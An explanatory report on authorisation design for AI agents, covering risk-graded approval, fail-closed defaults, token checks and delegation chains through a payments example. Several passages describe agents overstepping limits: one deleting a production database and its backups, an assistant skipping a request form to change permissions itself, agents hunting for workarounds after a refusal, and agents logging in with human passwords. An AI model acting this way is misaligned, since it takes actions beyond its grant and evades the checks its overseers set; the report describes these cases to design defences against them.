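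### Grading actions by risk

Since no one can estimate *B* and *L* for every request, organisations grade actions beforehand. One consideration is whether someone can undo the action, how quickly and at what cost, which can vary with circumstances. A deleted database can be restored if the backups are intact, but the PocketOS agent deleted the backups as well.

The size and spread of the harm matter too, and an action's immediate effect can understate them. Changing a supplier's account number in the register moves no money, but it diverts every later payment meant for that supplier. Data exposure needs separate attention because nobody can recall a document once an outsider has copied it. Effects on third parties also count, since a supplier or customer harmed by a mistake never agreed to the risk. It makes sense to grade an action by its worst feature, because even a small payment order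 is dangerous if it exposes every supplier's bank details.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, and medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator's knowledge. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit human approval. AWS recommends writing the tiers as Cedar policies and enforcing them at a gateway, before the agent can act.

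AegisAgent's *ADR-0005* (2026), a design record for an authorisation gateway, sets stricter defaults. The gateway requires approval for high-risk actions and denies critical ones. It also denies any request from an unknown agent or for an unknown tool.

The difference for the highest-risk actions matters when a reviewer is careless. Under AWS's tiers, one hurried approval is enough to let an agent delete a production database, whereas AegisAgent's defaults would block the deletion until someone changed a rule. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* narrows this gap. It recommends giving agents more freedom as they demonstrate good performance, but says some boundaries will likely stay permanent because crossing them would have unacceptable consequences.

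AWS's tiers classify actions and do not cover requests from agents the system cannot identify. AegisAgent has a default for such requests. Neither document reports results from use, so they are evidence of what engineers consider prudent, not how well the defaults work.

### What the national cyber agencies recommend

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its overall advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

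The agencies also recommend controls for agents that could do more damage, depending on what is unknown. A system should deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer. High-impact actions, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, need human approval beforehand. Organisations should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

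Refusing an unregistered agent makes sense if the registry is meant to be complete, because a missing entry is then a reason for suspicion. The advice to stop when uncertain is harder to apply, since something has to detect the uncertainty. According to the same guidance, language models are typically not trained to recognise when a question lies outside their knowledge. An agent that has taken a date from a forged invoice may not be uncertain. The gateway can detect the problem more reliably because it can check whether the date has a valid signature, and the agencies recommend a central decision point that checks every request as it arrives.

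The document accepts that caution can reduce efficiency. Until standards mature, it advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". It also recommends that agents keep working in part when some functions fail, so that an outage need not stop harmless work. It supports this advice with invented scenarios, not measurements.

### Failing closed and failing open in Kubernetes

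Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, can call an admission webhook before it creates, changes or deletes anything. The webhook is a separate service that checks or modifies the request. If it times out or returns an error, the failurePolicy setting determines whether Kubernetes fails closed or open. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, the default is Fail, which rejects the request, and the alternative is Ignore, which admits it.

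| Webhook | Request | Result under Fail | Result under Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Follows the rules | Admit | Admit |
| Working | Breaks the rules | Reject | Reject |
| Down | Follows the rules | Reject | Admit |
| Down | Breaks the rules | Reject | Admit |

The setting matters only when the webhook is down, and each value then gives the wrong result in one of the last two rows.

Failing closed can also prevent recovery. The Kubernetes documentation describes two webhooks that check each other's pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. If both go down at once, neither can restart, because each needs the other to admit it. In another example, a working webhook blocks its own recovery because it admits only pods with a certain label, which its own pods lack. When the machine running it becomes unhealthy, Kubernetes tries to move the webhook to another machine, and the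 webhook rejects its replacement. Cisco warns that if a webhook covers kube-system, the area for Kubernetes' own components, one failed call can start a chain of failures that brings down the cluster.

The usual remedy is to exclude those areas from the webhook's scope. This works, but the webhook no longer checks what agents write there, so the company needs to restrict access to those areas by other means.

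Kubernetes also recommends that a webhook fail open if its job is to modify requests, for example by filling in a default value. A separate check then validates the final result. Dana's company could treat its payments the same way. If a service that adds reference numbers to payment orders goes down, the orders can proceed without them, since a missing reference does little harm. The gateway should still refuse when it cannot check the account.

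The arrangement protects nothing if the validating check also fails open. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program run, sets its validation to Ignore by default, so Kubernetes skips the checks when KEDA's controller is unavailable (*Admission Webhooks*, KEDA 2.14 documentation). That may be reasonable for scaling settings, which an operator can correct later, but it would be a poor default for payments.

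### When doing nothing is unsafe

Refusal is itself sometimes dangerous. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that people use computers to obtain information. If a system refuses someone a file, she still has the information she had before. But when software controls a physical object, refusing a person's command can leave the object doing something harmful.

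Massacci argues that a designer has to ask whether the state after a refusal is safe. He cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to override the aircraft's anti-stall software, and a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection during an attack. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection and eventually shut down. Both cases support this point, but they are imperfect examples of access control because the aircraft's software acted on faulty sensor data and the heaters were running their own error-handling routine.

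Refusing a new payment is usually safe because the money stays in the company's account, but refusing to cancel a payment can lose the money. Suppose Dana spots a forged invoice at 15:30 and tells the payments agent to cancel a transfer that is waiting at the bank. If the gateway refuses the cancellation because the supplier register is down, the money goes to the fraudster. Cancelling should therefore depend on fewer checks than paying, since delaying a legitimate payment does much less harm than paying a fraudster.

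*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. The door keeps outsiders from entering but lets insiders leave in an emergency, because refusing entry and refusing exit have different consequences.

Refusal can also leave a task half done. Suppose the payments agent marks an invoice as paid in the ledger before the gateway refuses the transfer. The ledger is now wrong, and the supplier may wait weeks for its money. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that a similar problem arises when an owner withdraws access to a file that somebody is using. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may cause severe disruption.

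The agent can avoid much of this by asking for a decision on the whole task before it starts, and by updating the ledger only after the bank confirms the transfer. The company can also permit the agent in advance to reverse its own ledger entries, so that a refusal doesn't leave it stuck between two steps. With these measures, the gateway can still refuse a doubtful payment after work has begun.

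### Outages, accidental and deliberate

If every action has to pass through one decision service, a fault in that service can stop them all. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's Service Control, which authorises API requests and enforces usage limits, failed. Cyber Security News' *Google Massive Cloud Outage Linked to API Management System* reports that dozens of services were down for up to seven hours.

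The cause was a policy change that contained unintended blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds, according to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). The software had no proper handling for the error and crashed repeatedly. Google had released the new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never exercised it. In ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google says that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault in staging.

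The outage is a strong argument for testing policies as carefully as code and releasing both in stages, but a weaker one for failing open. BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that the failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, so some work could continue while new requests failed. Similarly, a payment gateway can let agents read invoices and prepare orders during an outage, then release the orders once the checks are working. A seven-hour delay rarely matters to a supplier who expects payment this week, but it could matter to a hospital that needs a patient's records.

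When AegisAgent's gateway is unreachable, its client software refuses actions that are high-risk or that change data. According to the design record, this makes timeouts, retries and other reliability work more important than in an ordinary service, but failing open would give unchecked access to an attacker who can cause an outage or who waits for one.

But failing closed lets anyone who can overload the gateway stop the company from paying its suppliers. Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing authorised use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and modification. An attacker who causes an outage may be able to take the company's money if the gateway fails open, but can only delay payments if it fails closed. For payments, the delay is usually the smaller loss, unless the attacker can keep the gateway down for weeks. Redundant servers and rate limits make either attack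 harder.

### What agents and staff do after a refusal

An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another way to reach the same goal. If the gateway refuses a bank transfer, the second agent might find a company card and use it to pay the same invoice. The agencies' guidance warns that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve a goal while defeating its purpose.

Default deny helps here because the card payment also needs a permission, and a company that overlooked this payment method will not have granted one. A list of prohibitions would have to anticipate every alternative. An agent could still bypass the gateway by using a stored card number directly on a supplier's website. The gateway can also treat repeated refusals as a warning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and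 prioritizing review of cases in which a human reviewer denied an action.

Staff also use workarounds. In a hypothetical scenario from the guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to approve payments. Research on system administrators supports the underlying concern.

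*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often respond to a refusal by trial and error and end up granting too much access, which it attributes partly to a lack of useful feedback. An earlier study, cited by Shen, Shan and Zhou in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, found that 38.1 per cent of access problems were resolved by over-granting. Its data came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to take problems they could not solve, so the figure may overstate the share in everyday work. Default deny can still undermine itself, because a wrongful refusal can lead someone to remove the rule that would have stopped a real attack.

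### Why a refusal should state its reason

Shen and colleagues describe a file server that refused a user's download and logged only that permission was denied. A setting was blocking file names that matched a certain pattern, but the administrators did not know this and made several changes by guesswork, some of which opened security holes. In five widely used server programs, between 14.1 and 64.7 per cent of the places where the code refuses access wrote no log message under default settings.

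The researchers built SECLOG, a tool that helps developers add the missing messages and details. They then gave six real access problems to 32 administrators. The administrators' fixes introduced 27 cases of excessive access with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also cut average diagnosis time by 64.2 per cent. This is good evidence that explanations reduce excessive access, though the study was small and tested people repairing server settings, not agents or those who supervise them.

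Giving a reason for each denial also helps distinguish a strict service from a misconfigured one that rejects everything. In *A denial with no reason is a bug*, Valdivia points out that the two look the same if both return only "denied". Harmless reads may still work, so the usual health checks show no fault. Valdivia writes for AgentTrust ID, which sells a product in this area, but her point doesn't depend on it. She recommends tests that attempt a risky action and check the decision, the stated reason and the audit record.

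A useful refusal at Dana's gateway would identify the agent, the action and the account, name the rule or missing fact that caused it, and state whether trying again could help. "The grant stops at €10,000" means the agent should give up or ask Dana for a wider grant. "The supplier register is unreachable" means the same request may succeed in ten minutes. An agent that receives only "denied" cannot tell which case applies, and is more likely to look for another way to perform the action.

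Giving an agent too much detail about a refusal also creates a risk. An agent that learns of the €5,000 limit, for example, can split an invoice to stay below it. The company can record the full reason in a log for its staff and send the agent a shorter one, such as "Dana must approve this invoice", which gives the next step without revealing the limit.

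## When the principal or the issuer cannot be verified

The rules at Dana's gateway limit what her agents may pay, so they help only if the gateway can tell which requests come from her agents. Suppose a payment order for €3,200 arrives at 15:10 with a real invoice and an approved supplier. The sender could support the order in any of four ways, but none would show that an agent is acting within Dana's grant.

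| What the sender presents | What the gateway can establish | Default for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | Nothing about the agent or its principal | Refuse and ask for a credential |
| A line of text claiming to act for Dana | Only that the sender wrote the line | Refuse and ask for a credential |
| Dana's own password or access key | That the sender has Dana's password or key | Refuse personal logins on any interface meant for software |
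| A signed credential from an issuer the company does not know | That whoever holds that issuer's key signed it | Refuse until the company has vetted the issuer |

An agent that claims to act for Dana without proof is refused just as an anonymous one is, because anyone can type a name. Either may be legitimate and can come back with a proper credential. A credential from an unknown issuer doesn't prove the claim either, however impressive it looks, because a fraudster can set up an issuer in an afternoon and sign a credential that names Dana.

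### Why a borrowed password is the hardest case

An agent that logs in with Dana's password passes the identity check, so the system treats it as Dana and never records its identity as unknown. The safeguards for missing facts, such as trying every possible value, therefore don't run.

The agent also gets every right Dana has, including rights she never meant to delegate. Her grant is limited to €10,000 and expires at 18:00, but her login has neither limit. Worse, Dana approves payments above €5,000, so an agent logged in as Dana could request a €7,500 payment and then approve it.

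The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from a standards body for digital identity, calls credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems. The foundation's members report private equity firms whose AI assistants use partners' logins to read email and documents for merger deals, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These members' accounts don't establish how common the practice is, but they do show how it makes records misleading. If an agent decides a claim wrongly, the log lists the adjuster as the person who decided it.

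In its August post, NIST singled out financial transactions and the sharing of health information, where an organisation must be able to prove who did what. It also described how the same problem could arise with agents that can ask their users for extra input during a task, since an agent could use that function to ask for a password.

Fixed access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them, usually give access to all of a service's functions, according to NIST. One remedy is to keep the key away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a particular operation and then carries it out itself.

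Banks faced the password problem on a large scale in autumn 2026, after Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and fill in forms for its user. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup confirmed in mid-October that they block outside agents from acting inside customers' accounts. Wells Fargo instead rewrote its terms so that, from 24 November, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's new terms, which apply from January 2027, contain a similar clause.

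Such clauses settle who bears the loss but don't help a bank find out whether the customer wanted the transfer, so if a forged invoice misleads the agent, the customer pays for the mistake.

It isn't clear how well the banks can detect these agents. The same legal update says a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent with a customer's password from the customer. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions. Both could be partly true, since a bank may notice unusual speed or an unfamiliar device even when the password is right. Schwab's chief executive spoke of blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money, but that figure excludes any attempts the firm missed. Nobody has confirmed that a customer lost money.

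Signs like these can justify a closer look at a payment, but they can't prove that Dana is at the keyboard. According to the banking source, a bank also can't simply call the activity unauthorised if the customer shared the password willingly. Dana's company can avoid most of this guesswork by accepting only agents' own credentials at its gateway. For Dana's approvals, it can require something an agent cannot produce, such as a tap on her passkey, a login key stored on her phone.

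### Five checks on a signed token

An agent with its own credential usually presents a token, a short block of data that the issuer has signed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The second agent's token identifies the issuer, Dana and the agent, along with the permitted payment and the system that should accept the token. The gateway makes five checks before it relies on any of this information.

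1. It looks up the issuer's name in its list of trusted issuers. The name is still only a claim at this point, and the gateway uses it to decide whose key to try.
2. It finds that issuer's public key. It must use the address it already has on file, because a forger could write the address of their own key into the token.
3. It checks the signature against the key.
4. It checks that the token names this gateway as its audience, the system for which the issuer made it.
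5. It checks that the sender holds a private key that belongs with the token, so that a thief who copied the token cannot use it.

A failed check can mean that a statement is false, or only that the gateway has not established it.

| Failure | Meaning | Default for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer not on the list | Not established, since the issuer may be honest | Refuse and refer the issuer for vetting |
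| Key server does not respond | Not established | Use a recent copy of the key, or refuse and allow a retry |
| Key server responds but does not list the key | False: the issuer does not currently vouch for this key | Refuse and require a new token |
| Signature does not match | False: the issuer did not sign this text | Refuse and alert security staff |
| Token names a different audience | False: the issuer made it for another system | Refuse and require a token for this gateway |
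| Token names no audience | Not established | Refuse |
| Proof of the sender's key is wrong | False: the sender has not shown that it holds the right key | Refuse and alert security staff |
| Sender offers no proof, or the token is not tied to a key | Not established | Refuse |

Nearly every row ends in refusal, but the distinction determines what happens next. A retry may succeed after an outage, but resending the same badly signed token is pointless. "False" applies only to the statement the gateway tested. A bad signature makes the token worthless as evidence, but Dana may still have authorised the payment, and the agent can ask the issuer for a new token.

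The audience check is easy to overlook because a token can be genuine but made for another system. Suppose the second agent also has a token for the company's ledger. An attacker who took over the ledger service could collect such tokens and present them at the gateway. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, guards against this. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens made for other systems and forbids them from passing a token they have received to the next service.

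For the fifth check, NIST mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a method that ties a token to a key held by the agent. The agent signs a fresh proof for each request with its private key. Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, because it has no such link. DPoP would not stop an attacker who misleads the agent with a forged invoice, since the agent would sign the harmful request itself.

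The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) separates a failed identity check from a lack of permission. A server returns error 401 for an invalid or expired token, in which case the agent needs a new credential. It returns error 403 when the token is valid but grants too little, and the agent then needs a wider grant.

Under the same Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, what a missing fact means can depend on whether the recipient was led to expect it. When a user approves access, the issuer sends a one-time code to the client, the program in which the agent runs. The issuer should include its own name with the code, so that a dishonest issuer cannot trick the client into handing over a code from an honest one. If the name is missing, the client must reject the response if the issuer has announced that it includes its name, but otherwise goes ahead. This exception keeps older issuers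 working but leaves them less protected, and the rules state that a later version is expected to make the name compulsory. The rules are stricter about PKCE, a defence against stolen codes. If an issuer's published settings do not mention PKCE, the client must refuse to proceed.

### An unknown issuer and an unreachable one

Waiting does not help with an issuer the company has never heard of. Even if the issuer's key server works and every signature matches, the gateway has no reason to believe what the issuer signs about Dana. Someone at the company has to find out who runs the issuer and which agents and principals it may vouch for. Similarly, when a service switches to a new issuer, MCP forbids clients from reusing credentials registered at the old issuer with the new one.

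If the company's own identity service is unreachable, the gateway still trusts the issuer but cannot fetch its current keys. Gateways normally cache these keys, because fetching them for every request would be slow. Suppose the identity service allows caching for one hour, the gateway fetched the keys at 14:30 and the key server fails at 14:50. The gateway can still verify the €3,200 payment at 15:10. From 15:30 it should refuse payments until it can fetch the keys again.

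A copy cannot show whether the issuer has since withdrawn a key. If someone stole the signing key and the company replaced it at 14:45, the gateway would keep accepting the thief's tokens until 15:30. Short-lived tokens would not help, since the thief could sign new ones. The company therefore accepts this risk for up to the maximum age it permits for a copy.

The OpenID Foundation wants systems to fail closed when they cannot validate the chain of trust behind an issuer, and it objects to "silent fallback" to previously cached keys. Using a cached key within the period that the issuer allows is normal, so the objection applies mainly to using it after that period ends. If the gateway kept extending the period during an outage, an attacker with a stolen key could keep using it for as long as they kept the key server down. An extra hour with an alert to staff may be reasonable for harmless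 reads, but the gateway should stop accepting the key for payments when the cached copy expires.

### What a verified identity leaves open

Suppose all five checks succeed, but the token identifies only the second agent, which works for all three of the company's finance managers. Dana may delegate payments of up to €10,000, while a colleague may delegate only €2,000. The gateway can identify the program that sent the order but cannot determine whose limit applies. OAuth lets software obtain a token on its own behalf, and that token need not name a user.

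OAuth Token Exchange, a standard for trading one token for another, can record both the user and the agent acting for them. The gateway can then distinguish a payment by Dana's agent from one Dana made herself. If the payments agent delegates to a second agent, the second agent's token also has to show how authority passed through the payments agent, which requires separate checks on the delegation chain.

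Even if the gateway has verified that Dana is the principal, she may not have authorised the action, as with the €12,000 payment. The product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a small failure of this kind in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester, whose identity was never in doubt, mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without any attack, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly.

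Vuppala proposes giving the agent authority for one named action on one named resource, and having the application that holds the resource refuse anything else. In his design, the agent can request access, but only a separate service can grant it, and the agent never sees that service's credential. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can express such narrow permissions, but someone in the organisation still has to decide what a user may delegate.

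### Matching the default to the action

Dana's company also receives requests from agents it does not run. A supplier's agent might ask how to submit an invoice, and another might ask to change the supplier's bank details. The company does not need to identify both to the same standard.

| Request from a supplier's agent | What the company should establish first |
|---|---|
| Read the published instructions for invoices | Nothing |
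| Check whether a numbered invoice has been paid | Nothing beyond the invoice number |
| Read the bank details on file | That the agent acts for that supplier |
| Change the bank details | That the agent acts for that supplier and has authority for this change |

These defaults follow from the break-even calculation for refusals. Even when the company doesn't require identification, it needs to limit the number of requests, because a harmless read repeated a million times can overload a server or reveal a pattern. It should refuse high-risk changes until it has established both identity and authority.

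The banks already treat viewing an account differently from moving money. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that outside agents can still view some account data but cannot send money or pay bills. The banks require the customer's permission even for viewing, which makes sense because a bank balance is private.

AegisAgent and the national cyber agencies set a stricter default, which is to deny every unregistered agent. This suits a company's internal systems, where staff can list every agent they run. On a public website, it would block unregistered agents that only read pages. MCP makes authorisation optional, so whoever runs the server decides whether to require it. A server that publishes opening hours can do without authorisation, but a server that moves money can also omit it and still conform to the standard.

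### Strangers on the open web

Refusing unidentified agents also shuts out legitimate agents from unfamiliar companies, which have no way to be on the list already. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), an account of a product launch, says businesses can block agents or let them sign in as customers, but those that block them may lose sales to competitors unless they have the market position of Amazon or JPMorgan. Descope sells a way around this choice, so it has an interest in making blocking look expensive.

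A bank that blocks agents may be protecting its profits as well as its customers. The National Law Review update lists among banks' concerns both security and the fear that agents will move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Refusing an agent without offering an alternative can also weaken security. NIST warns that people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure path is also the easy one for consumers. A customer whose agent is refused may give it a password, and the agent then looks like an ordinary customer to the website. Most businesses would struggle to notice, since only 23 per cent of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

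Delegated credentials are one way to offer that alternative. In October 2026, Meta and the customer-service company Sierra published a first draft of the Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy. Its website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, illustrates graded access with a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, lets an agent see reservations after its user signs in, and lets it book a room with the user's approval. The user signs in through OAuth, and the hotel issues a session tied to that agent.

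The draft lets customers choose only between read-only and write access, with finer limits planned for later, according to the independent tracker poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). Neither option would suit Dana, who wants to allow payments of up to €10,000 but no changes to bank details. Descope's product adds narrower permissions, such as letting a shopping agent place orders without touching the customer's payment methods.

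*Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposes registries that keep each agent's identity unique across providers, and registrars that verify the hardware behind an agent before issuing it a standard token. Any website could check the token with existing software, but each would have to decide which registrars to trust. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 24 November 2026 unless its author renews it.

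The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a real, unique person without revealing who that person is. A website could use this to stop one person from posing as a thousand customers. Such proof would not be enough for Dana's gateway, which must verify that the person is Dana or someone else with authority over the company's money.

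### How MCP identifies unfamiliar clients

Under *Client Registration* (2026), in the version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released on 28 July 2026, a client with an existing registration uses that first. Otherwise, it should use a Client ID Metadata Document, a small file that the client's maker publishes on its own website. The file's web address serves as the client's identifier.

Suppose a supplier's invoicing program tries to connect to the company's supplier portal. The program gives the address of its file to the portal's issuer, which fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the address exactly. The issuer also checks that the file lists the address where it will send the one-time code. The company can have the issuer accept only certain domains. A person at the supplier then signs in, sees the program's name and approves the access, and the issuer gives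 the program a token.

In the words of the original Model Context Protocol proposal, trust "flows from the client's domain, not prior registration". A file published on a web domain connects the program to that domain, and the sign-in connects the request to a person. Neither shows that the program is safe, and a fraudster can publish a valid file on a domain that resembles a well-known company's. The token can still limit what the program may do.

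Programs on a user's own computer are harder to identify. They often receive the one-time code at "localhost", an address that means "this machine". A malicious program on the same machine can present a well-known application's metadata document as its own and collect the code there. According to the Model Context Protocol, metadata documents alone cannot prevent this. The issuer must show the user where the code will go, should add a warning when the only destination is localhost, and may require further proof of the program's identity.

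The July release also deprecated the previous method, Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers itself automatically with each issuer. It still works for older systems, but Model Context Protocol (2026) plans to remove it in a future version. In June, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that an extension for central control of agents inside a company was stable. With it, Dana's company could use its own identity service to decide which MCP servers her agents may use, without asking her to approve each connection.

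These rules protect only the servers that apply them. Dhamsania (2026) warned in November that older servers may not have adopted the newer ones (*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). Before Dana's company connects an agent to an MCP server, it should find out which version of the protocol the server implements. It can also test the audience check by sending the server a token made for a different service.

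## When the delegation chain cannot be verified

The identity service signs Dana's grant to the payments agent, so the gateway can check that grant with that service's key. The second agent gets its authority from the payments agent, and the identity service may have no record of that step. The gateway therefore must check how authority passed from Dana to the agent that sent the request.

### What makes a chain valid

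A delegation chain is valid if it meets five conditions.

1. It starts at a trusted root, in this case the identity service that vouches for Dana.
2. The recipient of each grant signs the next one.
3. No grant is wider than the one before it in amount, suppliers, permitted actions or expiry.
4. The number of links stays within the company's limit.
5. The last recipient is the agent making the request.

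Each grant must also still be in force, which the gateway may have to check separately.

The second condition stops an attacker from joining two genuine but unrelated grants. Suppose a marketing agent signs a grant that lets the second agent pay for advertisements. An attacker could place it after Dana's grant to the payments agent, and both signatures would be correct. The chain would still be invalid, because Dana's grant went to the payments agent and the marketing agent signed the next link.

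An agent's effective authority is what every grant in its chain allows. If *G*₁ is the set of actions allowed by the first grant, *G*₂ the set allowed by the second, and so on, then

effective authority = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ.

Across the grants in a delegation chain, the lowest limit and the earliest expiry time apply, and only suppliers on every list are allowed. A ban in any grant applies to every agent further down the chain.

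Suppose the payments agent delegates a batch of invoices this time, and three suppliers, Arno, Belmont and Castor, are on the approved list.

| | Dana's grant | Payments agent's grant | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | €10,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Suppliers | Arno, Belmont, Castor | Belmont, Castor, Delta | Belmont, Castor |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 16:00 | 16:00 |

The second agent may pay Belmont €3,200 at 15:10, but not €4,500. It is not allowed to pay Arno, because the payments agent left that supplier out, or Delta, because Dana never included it.

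Delta also violates the third condition. A gateway that requires a valid chain would reject this whole chain, while a gateway that only computes the intersection would ignore Delta and pay Belmont. In a valid chain, both methods give the same result because each grant lies within the previous one, which makes the intersection the last grant.

Computing the intersection anyway protects against mistakes in the link-by-link check. *NostrAgent* (2026), a decentralised identity design for agents, compares each grant with its parent and treats an empty resource list as "unrestricted". It acknowledges that an unrestricted middle link loses the earlier restrictions. If Dana lists three suppliers, the payments agent leaves its list empty and the second agent's grant names a fourth, Delta, every comparison passes. The intersection of all the lists would contain no supplier, so the gateway would refuse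 the request.

Neither method can enforce a shared total. Suppose Dana also caps the day's total payments at €10,000, and the payments agent gives each of two sub-agents a grant with that cap. Both chains are valid, but together the sub-agents could spend €20,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that narrowing grants cannot determine which of two holders may use the last of a budget. The gateway needs a running balance that both chains draw on.

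### How a token carries the chain

OAuth Token Exchange can record a delegation chain inside a token. Under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the "act" claim identifies the current actor, and earlier actors sit inside it, oldest deepest. A simplified token for Dana's payment would look like this:

```
{ "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "pay",
  "act": { "sub": "second-agent",
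           "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" } } }
```

The standard requires a recipient to decide access using only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The earlier actors in this history are "informational only". The gateway should therefore base its decision on Dana, the second agent and the scope, and use the payments agent's name only for logging.

The rule keeps the gateway's job simple, since one issuer has already decided what the new token allows. But the nested claims contain the names of earlier actors without their grants, so the gateway cannot check that authority narrowed at each step. If the issuer mistakenly gives the second agent all of Dana's rights, the token will look normal. The issuer can check a separate claim, "may_act", before the exchange. This claim identifies a party that may act for someone else, but doesn't record how much authority that party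 may pass on.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain across successive exchanges, and proposes six profiles to supply them. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "delegation_chain" claim that recipients can verify cryptographically.

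Other tokens let an agent narrow its own authority without going back to the issuer. The best-known are macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon contains a tag computed from a secret key *k* with HMAC, a function that nobody can practically reverse. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new tag from the old one:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier), *t*ᵢ = HMAC(*t*ᵢ₋₁, restriction *i*).

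The payments agent could add the restrictions "at most €4,000" and "expires at 16:00", then give the second agent only the final tag. The second agent can add more restrictions but can't remove these two, because it can't recover the earlier tags. The gateway, which has *k*, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

The drawback of macaroons is that every verifier holds the key that creates them (Asor, 2026, *Agent Delegation Chain*). Dana's company could accept this for its own gateway but would be unlikely to give a supplier the key. Asor's draft uses public-key signatures instead. Its September 2026 version cryptographically ties each grant to its parent and describes an offline check that authority narrows, expiry never moves later and the chain stays within its depth limit.

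Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, describes a similar approach in which an agent can derive a token with equal or narrower authority while offline, and any enforcement point with the root issuer's key can verify it. This keeps delegation working while the identity service is down. But since nobody has to tell the issuer about the new token, the issuer may not know which agents now hold Dana's authority.

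The July 2026 text of *Transaction Tokens* describes tokens that carry the user's identity, the running program's identity and the authorisation context between services inside one trust domain, such as a company's own network. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends them to agents by reusing the existing "act" and "sub" claims. The tokens could carry Dana's identity from the payments agent to the gateway, but they are not designed to carry it to an outside organisation.

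*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is the furthest along of the drafts. According to its IETF record, the OAuth working group has reached consensus on it and planned to submit it for approval in December 2026. The agent-delegation drafts above are proposals by individual authors, and several overlap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals all aim to preserve the chain, narrow it at each step, tie it to a task and leave evidence for auditors. It describes this as a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus.

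### AgentCap: from the last link to the root

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that stands between agents and their tools. Before each tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a short-lived token for that action. In their sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session under these rules:

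- the action and resource stay the same,
- the number of permitted calls cannot rise,
- the expiry cannot move later,
- the remaining delegation depth must fall by at least one.

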